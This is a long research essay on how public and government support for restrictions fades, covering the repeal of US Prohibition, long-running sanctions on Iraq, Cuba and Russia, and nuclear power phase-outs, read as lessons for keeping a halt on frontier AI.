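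The closest thing to a modern survey is a set of face-to-face interviews that the market research firm Houser conducted for Hoover's campaign in 1932. Norpoth (2018), in *The American Voter in 1932*, found overwhelming support for repeal in these interviews and argued that Prohibition influenced the election more than the Depression did. Rauchway (2023), in *What did U.S. Voters Want from the New Deal in 1932?*, objects that the sample was too well off. Unemployment was 13% among respondents who had switched from Hoover to Roosevelt and 8% among those who stayed with Hoover, compared with around 23% nationally.

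That comparison is somewhat unfair, because the unemployment rate leaves out people who were not looking for work, such as most married women at the time, and the two groups leave out people who had voted Democratic all along. Still, Rauchway gives good reason to doubt that the Depression mattered so little. His criticism weakens the finding on repeal less, since organised labour had long opposed Prohibition and a sample with more unemployed workers would probably have shown more support for repeal.

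The 1933 votes on ratifying repeal are the best evidence of where opinion ended up. States elected delegates to special conventions, and candidates ran as "wet" (for repeal) or "dry" (against it), so each election worked much like a referendum. Wet candidates won about 73% of the votes nationwide, almost exactly the *Digest*'s figure from the year before, which suggests that its straw poll was fairly accurate that time. But some drys may have stayed at home because they expected to lose, and a single set of elections at the very end of Prohibition can't show when or why opinion changed.

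### A model of how voters learned what enforcement cost

García-Jimeno argues that many people supported Prohibition because they expected it to reduce crime, and stopped supporting it when crime rose. He fitted a mathematical model of this process to annual data from 1911 onwards on homicides, arrests for drunkenness and police spending in 66 cities. He estimated each city's moral views from its mix of religious denominations, because Baptists and Methodists, for example, tended to favour the ban, while Catholics and Lutherans tended to oppose it.

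Voters in the model have a moral view, *z*, which measures how much they mind other people's drinking and hardly changes over a lifetime. They don't know θ (theta), the amount of crime that results from suppressing a given amount of drinking, but they have a belief about it that experience can change.

Each city decides by majority vote how much of its budget to spend on police. More policing means less drinking but also less money for other services. A city can't separate the fight against ordinary crime from the enforcement of Prohibition, because the same officers do both. Slightly simplified, the crime rate is then:

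crime = local baseline + drinking + θ × drinking suppressed + chance

Drinking adds to crime directly, as the Anti-Saloon League had said. But suppressing alcohol leaves the trade to bootleggers, who can't take their disputes to court and may settle them with guns. If θ is greater than 1, suppressing a drink causes more crime than it prevents.

It follows that the value a voter places on suppressing one unit of drinking is:

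value = *z* + 1 − believed θ

The 1 stands for the crime that drinking itself causes, and drinkers also subtract their own enjoyment. García-Jimeno's 2011 estimates put the average city's starting belief about θ at −1.3 and the true average at about 1.4. If a voter with a mild moral objection (*z* = 1) learned the truth, the value of enforcement to her would fall from 3.3 to 0.6, a loss of more than 80%. For a neighbour with a strong objection (*z* = 5), it would fall from 7.3 to 4.6, and he would still want plenty of enforcement. This helps to explain why support for Prohibition barely changed in the driest counties.

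Each year, voters take the crime that the baseline and the remaining drinking don't explain and divide it by the amount of drinking suppressed to get a rough estimate of θ. Their new belief is a weighted average of their starting belief and all the estimates so far. Each estimate's weight grows with the square of the amount suppressed, so a year with twice as much suppression counts four times as much. Voters therefore learn quickly how much crime enforcement causes if their city enforces the law strictly, but learn almost nothing if it hardly enforces the law. Their updated belief affects how they next vote on policing. As they grow more pessimistic, they want less enforcement, and the black market expands.

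García-Jimeno (2016) attributes a 15% rise in the homicide rate to Prohibition enforcement. He finds that as cities learned and relaxed their policing, the alcohol market recovered to 60% of its earlier size. The ban was therefore still preventing about two-fifths of the former trade when Americans voted it out, which shows that a restriction can lose public support while achieving much of its purpose.

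The 15% depends heavily on the model. García-Jimeno's *Supplement to "The Political Economy of Moral Conflict"* (2016) also makes a simpler comparison that follows the same cities over successive years of state or national prohibition. By the eighth year, they had 2.4 more homicides per 100,000 people than they otherwise would have had, but the standard error was 2.3, so the effect could easily have been zero. The fall in drinking is much clearer. In the second year, the cities had 10.8 fewer arrests for drunkenness per 1,000 people, with a standard error of 2.5.

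The evidence on beliefs is indirect too. No pollster asked people in the 1920s how much crime they thought enforcement caused, so García-Jimeno infers their beliefs from police budgets. In his 2011 paper, a version of the model in which nobody learns fits the data much worse, which supports the general idea that voters learned. But the paper's estimate of the average belief about θ in 1929 is −0.6, which means that people in the average city still thought enforcement reduced crime. By then Massachusetts and Wisconsin had voted against the ban by wide margins. García-Jimeno suggests that his model makes learning too slow because its voters learn only from their own city, whereas a real voter in Milwaukee could read about gang killings in Chicago.

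He also used the 2011 model to simulate what would have happened if voters had known the true θ from the start. They would have chosen far less enforcement, almost half as much in the median city, and public opinion would have changed little because nothing would have surprised them. He concludes that the ban might have lasted longer. A campaign for an AI halt faces the same temptation to promise that the halt will have almost no drawbacks, and this result suggests that such a promise would make support less durable.

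### Three explanations and the order of events

Learning about crime is only one explanation for repeal. In *The Price of Prohibition*, Boudreaux and Pritchard argue that Congress wanted revenue from alcohol taxes after the Depression cut its income. Kyvig gives much of the credit to organised campaigning, especially by the Association Against the Prohibition Amendment (AAPA), led largely by wealthy businessmen, and the Women's Organization for National Prohibition Reform (WONPR). The table shows signs of public opinion alongside Boudreaux and Pritchard's figures for income tax receipts and the WONPR's membership claims, which Kyvig thinks are probably somewhat exaggerated.

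| Year | Sign of opinion | Income tax receipts (1930 dollars) | Claimed WONPR members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1928 | Massachusetts votes 62.6% for repeal | $2.12 billion | none |
| 1929 | Wisconsin votes 63.3% to end state enforcement | $2.27 billion | founded in May |
| 1930 | *Digest* poll: 69.5% for repeal or modification | $2.41 billion | 100,000 |
| 1931 | American Legion convention votes 1,008 to 394 to put the question to voters | $2.04 billion | 300,000 |
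| 1932 | *Digest* poll: about 74% for repeal | $1.29 billion | 1.1 million by the election |
| 1933 | Wet candidates win about 73% of ratification votes | $0.96 billion | 1.5 million |

Learning fits the early shift best. The homicide rate rose quickly in the first half of the 1920s and began to fall slowly around 1926, and the big referendum defeats came between 1926 and 1929, while the economy was booming. Kyvig describes a survey of 110 daily newspapers that gives more direct evidence. Papers that supported Prohibition outnumbered opponents by more than two to one in 1919, but by 1930 the two sides were equal. Editors who changed sides most often cited crime, corruption and the failure of enforcement.

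Some of the early opposition had causes other than learning. New York repealed its enforcement law in 1923, before crime had peaked, and García-Jimeno attributes this mainly to the moral views of its large urban population. Learning also can't explain why Congress took so long to respond. In February 1929, after most of the state votes described above, Congress increased the penalties for violating Prohibition. Fewer than a third of senators and fewer than a quarter of representatives voted against the increase. Four years later, two-thirds of each chamber voted for repeal.

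Boudreaux and Pritchard attribute that reversal to the government's need for tax revenue. For decades before the First World War, liquor taxes had supplied about a third of federal revenue, so a national ban would have cost Congress more than it could afford. The income tax removed this obstacle. It brought in $125 million in 1916 and $2.3 billion in 1918, and Congress approved the Eighteenth Amendment in 1917. By 1933, income tax receipts had fallen 60% from their 1930 level after adjusting for prices, and taxing alcohol became attractive again. The Democratic platform of 1932 called for legal beer partly to raise "a proper and needed revenue". After repeal, liquor taxes rose from 2% of federal revenue in 1933 to 13% in 1936. A leader of the repeal fight in the House said in 1934 that without the revenue argument, repeal would have taken at least ten more years.

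The need for tax revenue is a good explanation of why Congress acted when it did, but it doesn't explain well why the public turned against Prohibition. Income tax receipts were still rising in 1930, when the *Digest* found most respondents against the existing law and 14 state Democratic parties endorsed repeal, Kyvig reports. Boudreaux and Pritchard reply that unpopular laws often stay on the books for years if nobody gains much from repealing them, citing unenforced state laws against adultery. That is a fair point about legislators, but repeal still depended on public opinion, since a Congress short of money would have gained little by legalising alcohol if most voters had still wanted it banned.

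The Depression also affected support for Prohibition in several other ways, which makes the effect of lost revenue hard to isolate. It put millions out of work, so the promise of brewery jobs mattered more, and it helped Democrats win power. It also ruined one of the drys' best arguments. Throughout the 1920s they had credited Prohibition with making the country prosperous, because workers supposedly spent their money on useful goods instead of drink. When prosperity ended, opponents used the same argument against Prohibition, which shows how defending a restriction by pointing to good times can leave it vulnerable in a downturn.

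The vote to legalise beer suggests what moved legislators. In March 1933, nine days after taking office, Roosevelt asked Congress to legalise beer with 3.2% alcohol, which it could do by ordinary law before repeal. The bill passed the House by 316 to 97. Poelmans and colleagues found that party affiliation and special interests were particularly important in explaining the votes. Farmers stood to gain as well as brewers, and the price of barley nearly doubled in the month after the bill passed. This supports Boudreaux and Pritchard's general view that legislators follow interests, although the profits of brewers and barley growers are a different interest from the federal government's need for cash.

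Organised campaigning came too late to have caused the first change in opinion. The Women's Organization for National Prohibition Reform was not founded until May 1929. The Association Against the Prohibition Amendment (AAPA) campaigned hard in the Massachusetts and Wisconsin referendums but did little in Montana and North Dakota, and large numbers voted against Prohibition in all four states. The vote against Prohibition was 9 to 15 points higher where the AAPA campaigned, but those states may have been more opposed to begin with.

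Campaigners mattered more in persuading politicians that repeal was safe to support. Both sides had assumed that women, who had done much to bring Prohibition about, would defend it almost unanimously. Pauline Sabin, a prominent New York Republican, had supported the ban because she thought it would help her two sons, but she came to believe it was teaching children to disrespect the law. She founded the Women's Organization for National Prohibition Reform after hearing the head of the Women's Christian Temperance Union (WCTU) tell Congress that she represented the women of America. By December 1931 Sabin's group claimed 400,000 members, more than the WCTU. The former senator James Wadsworth said this growth made many men realise that repeal might be possible.

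The AAPA tried to influence both parties. John Raskob, one of its major donors, was also chairman of the Democratic National Committee and paid $15,000 to $30,000 a month to keep the party's national organisation running. In Pennsylvania's 1930 Republican primary for governor, the AAPA ran its own candidate, who took 281,000 votes. Most of these would apparently have gone to the favourite of a faction that had refused to take a clear position on Prohibition, and that candidate lost the nomination by 15,000 votes. A dry candidate won, but the AAPA had shown that avoiding the issue could lose a candidate the nomination.

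Meanwhile, the drys grew weaker. Contributions to the Anti-Saloon League were declining before the Depression and then dropped sharply. Newspapers reported that the movement's most powerful leader, Bishop James Cannon, had speculated in stocks, hoarded flour during the war and had an affair. Kyvig writes that the drys had nobody of equal stature or skill to replace him. A law can stay in force from day to day without a mass movement, but it may need one when organised opponents appear, and by then the people who got it passed may have moved on or died.

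Congress also became more divided by party over Prohibition. In 1917, 69% of voting House members in each party supported the Eighteenth Amendment. Later, 85% of Democrats but only 55% of Republicans voted for repeal, according to figures in García-Jimeno's supplement. Opinion on AI in 2026 resembles the 1917 pattern more than the 1933 one. Prohibition entered the Constitution with bipartisan support, but once one party found it could gain from opposing the ban, a single election gave that party control of Congress and the White House.

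### How state conventions removed a veto point

Even with overwhelming support in Congress, repeal would still have depended on the state legislatures. Many of them gave rural areas more seats than their population justified, and rural areas tended to be dry. Each legislature also had two chambers, so repeal by this route needed majorities in 72 chambers across 36 states. Drys could block it by holding one chamber in each of 13 states.

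Opponents first tried to avoid this obstacle in court. In 1930 the lawyer Selden Bacon argued that the Eighteenth Amendment was invalid because it took away individual rights. He said only the people could surrender these rights, through specially elected conventions like those that had ratified the original Constitution. A federal judge in New Jersey agreed that the amendment was void, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed him in February 1931. It held that Article V of the Constitution lets Congress choose whether state legislatures or conventions ratify an amendment.

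The defeat turned out to be useful because it reminded people that Congress could ask for state conventions to approve an amendment, which states had not done since the Constitution was adopted. When the Senate took up repeal in 1933, it changed the draft resolution to require conventions, partly because senators thought they would better reflect the popular will, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-First Amendment and the End of Prohibition, Part 3*.

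Repeal still needed 36 states, but conventions rather than legislatures would decide whether to ratify it. Voters chose the delegates on this issue alone, so dry legislators from thinly populated districts had no special power to block it. Congress proposed the Twenty-first Amendment on 20 February 1933, and it became law on 5 December. According to Oxford University Press, it is still the only amendment that states have ratified by convention. By Kyvig's count, repeal took eighteen months from the day a major party first backed it.

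Putting Prohibition in the Constitution therefore delayed repeal by several years, but it gave less protection than it seemed to. Prohibition's supporters had counted the points at which repeal could be blocked under the usual amendment procedure, but their opponents used another procedure that the Constitution also allowed. The drafters of an AI treaty might make the same mistake if they protected it against a hostile legislature but left a president free to withdraw alone.

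### What differs from a halt on AI

Prohibition banned a product that huge numbers of Americans already enjoyed, and many of them kept buying it. A halt on frontier AI would forbid systems that nobody has used yet, so few people would look for an illegal supplier unless the halt also withdrew existing models.

Alcohol was also easy to make at home or in a small workshop, from grapes, corn sugar or hops. In the South alone, the authorities seized more than 43,000 distilleries, stills and still parts in 1929–30, but the trade continued. Frontier training is much harder to hide, so inspectors would have little need to search people's homes, and a halt would be unlikely to create gangs like the bootleggers whose violence helped turn voters against Prohibition.

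This advantage would shrink if better algorithms let small groups develop forbidden capabilities with ordinary equipment. Enforcement would then affect many more people, few of whom would remember why the halt had begun.

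## How support for economic sanctions changes over years and decades

A halt on frontier AI would last only as long as several governments kept it up together, and economic sanctions are the closest precedent for that. A group of countries, the senders, restricts trade or finance with another country, the target, to make it change its behaviour. Sanctions also hurt the senders, because their exporters lose customers or their drivers pay more for fuel. Each sender could do better by leaving while the others stayed, since its companies could take the business that the others had refused. Each departure makes the remaining sanctions less effective and gives the other senders a reason to leave too.

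If one government resumed frontier training, its rivals would be tempted to follow, as countries are when another breaks sanctions, but much more would be at stake. Breaking sanctions gets a country some oil contracts or cheaper gas, while breaking a halt might give it a large military or economic lead, or result in a system that harmed it along with everyone else. Sanctions also mostly hurt an outsider, who can lobby or bribe the countries imposing them to stop, whereas a halt would bind the countries that agreed to it.

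Sanctions can weaken because voters stop favouring them, because governments stop agreeing on them, or because forbidden goods cross the border even while governments still agree. The law can stay the same while this happens, as it did for Iraq.

### Iraq, 1990–2003

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. Four days later the United Nations Security Council banned nearly all trade with Iraq. Van Bergeijk (2019) calls these sanctions almost watertight. After an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out in early 1991, the Council kept the sanctions to make Iraq give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its long-range missiles.

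The Council set no end date for the sanctions, so lifting them required another decision, which any of the five permanent members could veto. The United States and Britain could therefore keep the sanctions in force even if every other government wanted them lifted.

Iraq depended on oil exports and imported most of its food, so sanctions quickly made ordinary people poor. In 1999 UNICEF, the UN children's agency, published a survey it had carried out with the Iraqi government. The survey found that 131 of every 1,000 children in the centre and south died before the age of five, up from 56 in the late 1980s. UNICEF calculated that half a million more children had died than would have died if the earlier decline in mortality had continued, and campaigners blamed the sanctions.

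Surveys after 2003 found no such rise, and the demographers Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli concluded in 2017 that the Iraqi government had rigged the data. Iraqis did suffer real hardship, but the most influential figure was false, and it weakened support for the sanctions years before anyone could disprove it. Estimates of how many patients had died waiting for AI-designed drugs would be at least as hard to check.

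The Council tried to keep the sanctions while relieving the hardship through the oil-for-food programme. From December 1996, Iraq could sell up to $2 billion of oil every six months. The money went into a UN-controlled account, mostly to buy food, medicine and other civilian goods. The Council raised the limit in 1998 and abolished it in December 1999. Denis Halliday, who ran the UN's humanitarian work in Iraq, thought the programme was not enough and resigned in protest in 1998. His successor, Hans von Sponeck, did the same in 2000.

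The oil-for-food programme probably helped the sanctions on Iraq last, because it answered some of the strongest objections to them. But it let Iraq choose its trading partners, and Iraq favoured companies from Russia, France and China, three permanent members of the UN Security Council that wanted to ease the sanctions. A committee under Paul Volcker, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, reported in 2005 that Iraq had sold $64 billion of oil through the programme and taken about $1.8 billion in illegal surcharges and kickbacks from more than 2,000 companies.

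Smuggling outside the programme earned Iraq about $11 billion, roughly six times as much. The United States and Britain, the coalition's two strictest members, tolerated much of the smuggling to Jordan and Turkey because these allies had lost trade. Enforcement therefore weakened partly because the countries imposing the sanctions wanted to hold the coalition together.

The Security Council split publicly over Iraq after December 1998, when weapons inspectors left the country and the United States and Britain bombed it. A year later the Council created a new inspection agency, but Russia, France and China abstained. In September 2000 Russian and French planes began landing in Baghdad over American and British objections, and by the end of that year Iraq was pumping oil through Syria without UN permission. The sanctions still remained legally in force until May 2003. The Council lifted most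 of them that month, after an American-led invasion that began in March had removed the government they targeted.

American investigators then found no stockpiles of banned weapons and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons in 1991. The sanctions and inspections had largely achieved their purpose, even as the coalition behind them was breaking up. While the sanctions were in place, the governments that most feared Iraq thought the lack of evidence meant it was hiding weapons, and those that wanted to trade with it thought the danger had passed. Parties to an AI halt could easily split the same way after ten uneventful years.

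### Cuba since 1962

President John F. Kennedy banned nearly all trade with Cuba in February 1962, after Fidel Castro's government seized American property and allied itself with the Soviet Union. The embargo has outlasted both Castro and the Soviet Union, although nearly all of the United States' partners in the embargo abandoned it long ago.

In 1964 the Organization of American States, which includes most countries in the Americas, told its members to cut diplomatic and trade ties with Cuba. Mexico refused, several other governments restored relations in the early 1970s, and in 1975 the organisation let each member decide for itself. The European Union never joined the embargo but had milder sanctions of its own. *How Do International Sanctions End?* (Grauvogel and Attia, 2020) cites a Reuters report that the EU dropped these in 2008 against American wishes.

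The UN General Assembly has condemned the US embargo on Cuba almost every year since 1992. The first vote was 59 to 3, with 71 abstentions. By 2016 it was 191 to 0, and even the United States abstained. American lobbying won back a few governments in 2025, when the vote was 165 to 7. The votes are not binding, and the embargo is still in place.

Public opposition in the United States has not ended the embargo on Cuba either. In December 2016 the Pew Research Center found that 73% of Americans favoured lifting it. The embargo has stayed in place mostly because a law took the decision away from the president and a small group of voters cared a great deal about keeping it.

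Until 1996, a president could have ended the US embargo on Cuba on his own authority. In February of that year, Cuban fighter jets shot down two of an exile group's small planes, killing four people. Within three weeks, President Bill Clinton signed the Helms–Burton Act, which had stalled in Congress. The act keeps the embargo in force until Congress passes a new law to end it or the president certifies that Cuba has a transitional government that is working towards free elections and does not include Fidel Castro or his brother Raúl.

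Even majorities in both houses of Congress may not be enough to loosen sanctions. In 2003 the House and the Senate both voted to stop enforcing the ban on travel to Cuba, but President George W. Bush threatened a veto and congressional leaders dropped the provision from the final bill. The rule they failed to remove had resulted from an alarm that dominated the news for a few weeks in 1996.

The Helms–Burton Act makes the embargo hard to end but does much less to keep it strict. Presidents kept the power to license exceptions, which Barack Obama used to allow far more travel and business after 2014. Donald Trump reversed much of that. If an AI halt gave leaders a similar power, one of them could make it largely ineffective without repealing it.

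The voters who cared about the embargo were Cuban Americans. They make up less than 1% of the population, but most live in Florida, which both parties thought they could win for much of this period. Florida decided the 2000 presidential election by 537 votes. Someone in Ohio who told Pew that the embargo should end was unlikely to choose a candidate on that basis, while an exile in Miami might well vote on the issue. The embargo benefited because the issue was more salient to its supporters than to its opponents.

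Florida International University's polls of Cuban Americans in the Miami area found that 87% favoured the US embargo on Cuba in 1991, 48% in 2014 and 60% in 2020. The recovery came after Trump had taken a harder line, though the polls can't show that he caused it. An AI halt has no obvious equivalent of these voters, since the investors and companies with the most money at stake would want it lifted.

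### The European Union and Russia since 2014

The European Union adopted economic sanctions on Russia on 31 July 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea and Russian-backed separatists shot down a Malaysian airliner. It greatly expanded them after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. They now cover trade, finance, energy, and technology with military uses, according to *Russia's war of aggression against Ukraine* (2026), a statement from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS).

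Public support for economic sanctions on Russia has held up well. In Eurobarometer, the European Commission's regular opinion survey, 78% of EU citizens supported them in the summer of 2022, 74% in early 2023 and 72% that autumn. Support was still about 72% in the spring of 2025. The initial decline happened during a period that included the highest inflation since the euro began.

This is some evidence that a costly restriction can stay popular, but the question doesn't mention any cost, and the war was in the news every day. Support was also much lower than the average in Bulgaria, Cyprus, Greece and Slovakia, each of which has a veto as a member state.

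EU sanctions expire on a set date unless all 27 governments agree to renew them. Until 2026, they had to do this every six months. Any one government could therefore end the sanctions by refusing to renew them, whereas any permanent member of the Security Council could keep the Iraq sanctions in place by vetoing their removal. Yet EU governments renewed the economic sanctions more than 20 times in a row.

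Governments that objected used the renewal deadlines to bargain. Viktor Orbán, Hungary's prime minister, did this most often until he lost power in 2026. That June, under a new Hungarian government, EU leaders agreed for the first time to renew the economic sanctions for a full year, as ntv's *EU verlängert Russland-Sanktionen erstmals um zwölf Monate* (2026) reported. The sanctions now run until 31 July 2027. Bulgaria was already blocking the next set of measures when the leaders met.

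A separate list imposes asset freezes and travel bans on people and companies linked to the war. It had just over 2,600 names in September 2025, according to RFE/RL's *Compromise Reached As EU Approves Blacklist Rollover For 6 Months*, and nearly 3,000 a year later. In September 2026 France joined Slovakia in demanding that the EU remove Alisher Usmanov, a Russian-Uzbek mining billionaire. A French diplomat said France had a specific national security problem and wanted to help partners who had approached it about him. A day before the renewal deadline, ambassadors could agree only to extend the sanctions by seven days, according to The Straits Times' *EU envoys extend Russia sanctions by seven days to debate six-month renewal* (2026).

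Latvia strongly opposed removing anyone. But the EU removed Usmanov and Mikhail Fridman, a banking billionaire whose delisting Luxembourg supported, and renewed the rest of the list for 36 months, until September 2029. The Insider's *EU extends Russia sanctions for three years* (2026) quotes an Irish official who called this a "difficult compromise". Belgium abstained, according to The Brussels Times' *EU members extend Russia sanctions but delist two oligarchs* (2026).

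The deal was a good one for supporters of the sanctions. They gave up two prominent names out of about 3,000, and in return the list won't come up for renewal for three years. But the episode also shows that members who support a policy can threaten the coalition behind it. France is one of the countries most committed to pressure on Russia, as its diplomat pointed out, and it still held up the renewal over a problem of its own.

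### Why tightening is harder than renewing

EU governments have found it much harder to agree on new sanctions than to renew old ones. EU diplomats had hoped that Orbán's departure would make agreement easier. Jozwiak reports in *EU's 'Swiss Cheese' Russian Sanctions Package Exposes Persistent Divisions* that governments instead stripped back the 21st package in July 2026 as they argued over Russian fish, travel visas and a cap on the price of Russian oil. Euronews' *Chaotic sanctions negotiations expose cracks in EU front versus Russia* (2026) describes a series of veto threats from governments protecting national interests.

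The European Commission proposed a 22nd package of sanctions against Russia on 23 November. It would cut about 60 more Russian banks off from European transactions and blacklist more than 70 tankers in the "shadow fleet" that carries Russian oil in evasion of sanctions. EUalive's *22nd package against Russia* (2026) reports growing fatigue among the member states, but most of the objections it lists are about money. Hungary and Slovakia have protected their oil and gas supplies. France, Germany and Italy have asked for exemptions for their industries, and Greece, Cyprus and Malta have resisted rules that would cost their shipping companies business.

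A Greek government that votes to renew ten years of sanctions and then objects to a new shipping rule is accepting costs it has already adjusted to and resisting a new one, so "fatigue" is probably the wrong word. The EU can also still agree on measures that cost its members little. Its July package included the largest batch of individual listings in four years (Council of the EU, *Press releases and statements*, 2026), and in October it blacklisted another 1,569 Russian arms suppliers and their bosses (Zoria, *EU blacklists 1,569 Russian arms suppliers and their bosses*, 2026).

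This is a serious problem for an AI halt, because improving algorithms would make it possible to build increasingly dangerous systems under the same limits. Members would have to keep lowering the limits, and each reduction would affect companies and universities that the halt had not previously restricted. Judging by the European evidence, governments could keep renewing such a treaty for a long time while refusing the changes needed to keep it effective.

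### When the largest partner eases off

The United States tested European unity most severely in the autumn of 2026. In September Congress passed the Lindsey Graham Act, a bipartisan bill that required new sanctions and tariffs. Trump waived the main ones days before they were due to start, according to EUalive's *Trump waives key Russia-related sanctions before they take effect* (2026). In October he also eased sanctions on Russian diesel to lower energy costs before the midterm elections, according to The New Indian Express' *EU says lifting diesel sanctions gives Russia 'revenues to wage war'* (2026).

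The sanctions still had political support, since majorities in both chambers had just voted to toughen them. But one leader could make exceptions, and fuel prices mattered more to him a month before an election. An AI halt could face the same problem in any election year with a weak economy.

Other members did not quickly follow the United States. The EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, called the waiver "regrettable" and said that sanctions had already deprived Russia of more than €1 trillion, according to The Brussels Times' *EU condemns US waiver of Russia sanctions, warns of weakened global pressure* (2026). The EU's 1,569 new listings came within days of the American decision on diesel. Two months is too short to rule out a slower breakup, though, and IAI, an Italian foreign policy institute, sees the widening gap over sanctions as a symptom of diverging American and European foreign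 policies.

Europe could keep up its sanctions because they still do some good when a major partner leaves. Russia loses European customers whether or not Americans buy its diesel. A halt on frontier AI would do much less good after such a departure, since one country with enough chips could build the system everyone else had agreed not to build. If the United States left, the remaining members would still bear the full burden of the halt but get little of the protection.

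### How sanctions usually end

The sanctions on Iraq, Cuba and Russia are famous partly because they lasted so long, which makes them a misleading guide to the average case. *International Sanctions Termination, 1990–2018* covers 399 cases that were in force in 1990 or began later. Senders had lifted more than 73% of them by 2018, although a few, such as Western arms embargoes on China, had stayed in place for decades with no sign of relief.

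Fewer than a third of cases end with the target doing everything the senders asked, according to *The Termination of International Sanctions*, a project summary from GIGA, the German research institute where the dataset originated. So in at least half of the cases that ended, the senders settled for less or gave up. If an AI halt followed this pattern, it would be more likely to end in a compromise or a loss of will than in a solution to the safety problem. The 73% is not the chance that a restriction fails within a given time, because the dataset mixes sanctions that were decades old with others that had only just begun.

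*The termination of international sanctions*, by Attia, Grauvogel and von Soest, separately analyses sanctions that end because the target complies and those that end because the sender capitulates, lifting them without getting what it wanted. According to the GIGA summary, the causes differ significantly. Targets are more likely to comply when their economies are weak and their politics unstable. That result doesn't carry over to AI, because a halt has no target to put under pressure. The counterpart of compliance would be a technical solution to alignment, which economic pressure doesn't bring sooner. Capitulation carries over more directly, since governments could lift a halt while the danger remained.

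Krustev and Morgan (2011), in *Ending Economic Coercion*, study how the reasons sanctions end change the longer the sanctions last. Some researchers explain the end of sanctions by bargaining between sender and target. Others look at domestic politics, especially changes in the coalition of interests that keeps a government in power. Krustev and Morgan point out that bargaining can't easily explain very long episodes. Two governments that have faced each other for twenty years know what the other will accept, so they should already have made a deal or stopped trying. Changes of ruling coalition can't explain very short episodes, because few governments fall within months. They argue that both matter, but that influence shifts from bargaining to domestic realignment as an episode goes on.

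If that is right, whether a halt survived its twentieth year would depend more on who was governing the United States and China than on what negotiators had originally traded. New governments don't always weaken a restriction, as Hungary's change of government showed in 2026. In a 2004 analysis of 47 sanctions episodes, Fiona McGillivray and Allan Stam found that changes of leader strongly affected how long sanctions lasted in non-democratic states but made no clear difference in democracies. The sample is small, but the result is a reason to worry about a succession in China as well as about American elections.

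### Why the effect fades before the law does

Sanctions that succeed mostly do so in their first two years. *Potential early phase success and ultimate failure of economic sanctions* (Dizaji and van Bergeijk, 2013) explains this by how the sanctioned country's economy adjusts. Losses are greatest when trade first stops, because factories lack parts and exporters lack buyers. The country then finds new suppliers, makes substitutes at home and moves workers into other industries. As its losses shrink, it has less to gain from giving in to restore trade.

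One study modelled the effects of an oil boycott on Iran with a vector autoregression, which predicts each of several variables from the recent past of all of them. It simulated the boycott as a sudden fall in Iran's income from oil and gas, then followed the effects year by year on other variables, including how democratic the political system was. In the model, the fall pushed Iran towards democracy, but the effect was significant only in the first two years. After six or seven years it had turned negative, leaving Iran less democratic than it would otherwise have been.

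Evidence from one country is weak support for a general rule, and an oil price shock is an imperfect substitute for a boycott. Iranians who lose income because world oil prices fall may blame their own government, but under a boycott they may blame foreigners and rally behind their government. The exact number of years therefore deserves little weight. The broader idea that targets adapt is more convincing, because Iraq adapted through smuggling and Russia is now doing so with its shadow fleet.

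Countries that impose sanctions adapt too, which may help explain why European support levelled off. Russia supplied about 45% of the EU's gas imports in 2021 and about 19% in 2024. By then Europeans had paid for much of the switch to other suppliers, and dropping the sanctions would have brought them less relief than in 2022.

An AI halt would probably not become easier to bear in this way. Companies could move their engineers and chips to permitted work within a few years, but the postponed benefits would keep adding up. Enforcement would also get harder, as it does under sanctions, because people would have more time to learn how to get around the rules.

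## Nuclear power bans as memories of accidents fade

Several countries banned nuclear power or decided to phase it out after an accident, and some have since reversed the decision. Their experience is probably the best record of what happens to a technology restriction adopted out of alarm. As with a halt on frontier AI, governments acted mainly to prevent a rare catastrophe, and most people paid for the restriction indirectly, for example through higher electricity bills. Pollsters have asked about nuclear power for forty years, so the record is much longer than the one for lockdowns.

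Three accidents shaped these policies most. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, though little radiation escaped. In April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded and spread fallout over much of Europe. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to three meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan.

Support for a nuclear power ban may fall because people forget the accident, but it may also fall because electricity gets expensive, a war threatens fuel supplies, climate change makes low-carbon power more attractive, or a new generation grows up. It matters which of these reduced support for past bans, because a decades-long AI halt would have to survive forgetting in any case but might never face anything like an energy crisis.

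### Sweden and Italy before Fukushima

Sweden held a referendum on nuclear power in March 1980. Open Access Government's *Research to reduce polarisation in the Swedish energy policy debate* (2023) describes how the Three Mile Island accident had increased resistance to nuclear power and influenced the result. All three options on the ballot led to an eventual phase-out. The winning option, with 39%, promised to take account of the electricity needed for "employment and welfare", which left the timing open. Parliament then set 2010 as the end date but let companies finish the reactors they were building, and the number in operation rose from six to twelve.

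When 2010 arrived, ten were still running. Only the two reactors at Barsebäck, across the water from Copenhagen, had closed, in 1999 and 2005.

The SOM Institute at the University of Gothenburg has asked Swedes about the long-term future of nuclear power every year since 1986. *Gör Sverige kärnkraftsstort igen* (Holmberg, Karlsson and Rönnerstrand, 2026) counts people as favouring a phase-out if they want to close the reactors soon, or to run them until they wear out and not replace them. By that measure, 75% favoured a phase-out a few months after Chernobyl. The share was still 57% in 1998 but had dropped to 34% by 2003.

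That drop came as Sweden began closing a working power station, Barsebäck, under the phase-out. Closing it lacked majority support even among supporters of the governing Social Democrats. A loss of 23 points in five years is hard to explain by people forgetting Chernobyl, which could account for a slower decline, even allowing for small changes in the answer options. Many Swedes seem to have liked the phase-out as a distant aim and then disliked what it involved.

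In June 2010, Sweden's parliament voted 174 to 172 to let companies replace old reactors with new ones. *The Will of the People?* (Holmberg and Hedberg, 2017) describes the vote as one of several changes of direction in the country's nuclear policy since the 1970s.

Italy acted faster. In November 1987, a year and a half after Chernobyl, large majorities voted to repeal laws that helped the state build nuclear plants. The questions did not mention a ban, but the government treated the result as a ban and closed the last two plants in 1990, according to World Nuclear News' *Italians do not rule out future use of nuclear energy*. In 2009, the Senate gave final approval to a law to bring back nuclear power. The Italian and French power companies ENEL and EDF planned four large reactors, as Electricity Forum's *Italian senate approves return of nuclear power* reported.

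In the autumn of 2010, Chancellor Angela Merkel's government loosened Germany's phase-out, which dated from 2000, extending the lives of the country's reactors by an average of 12 years.

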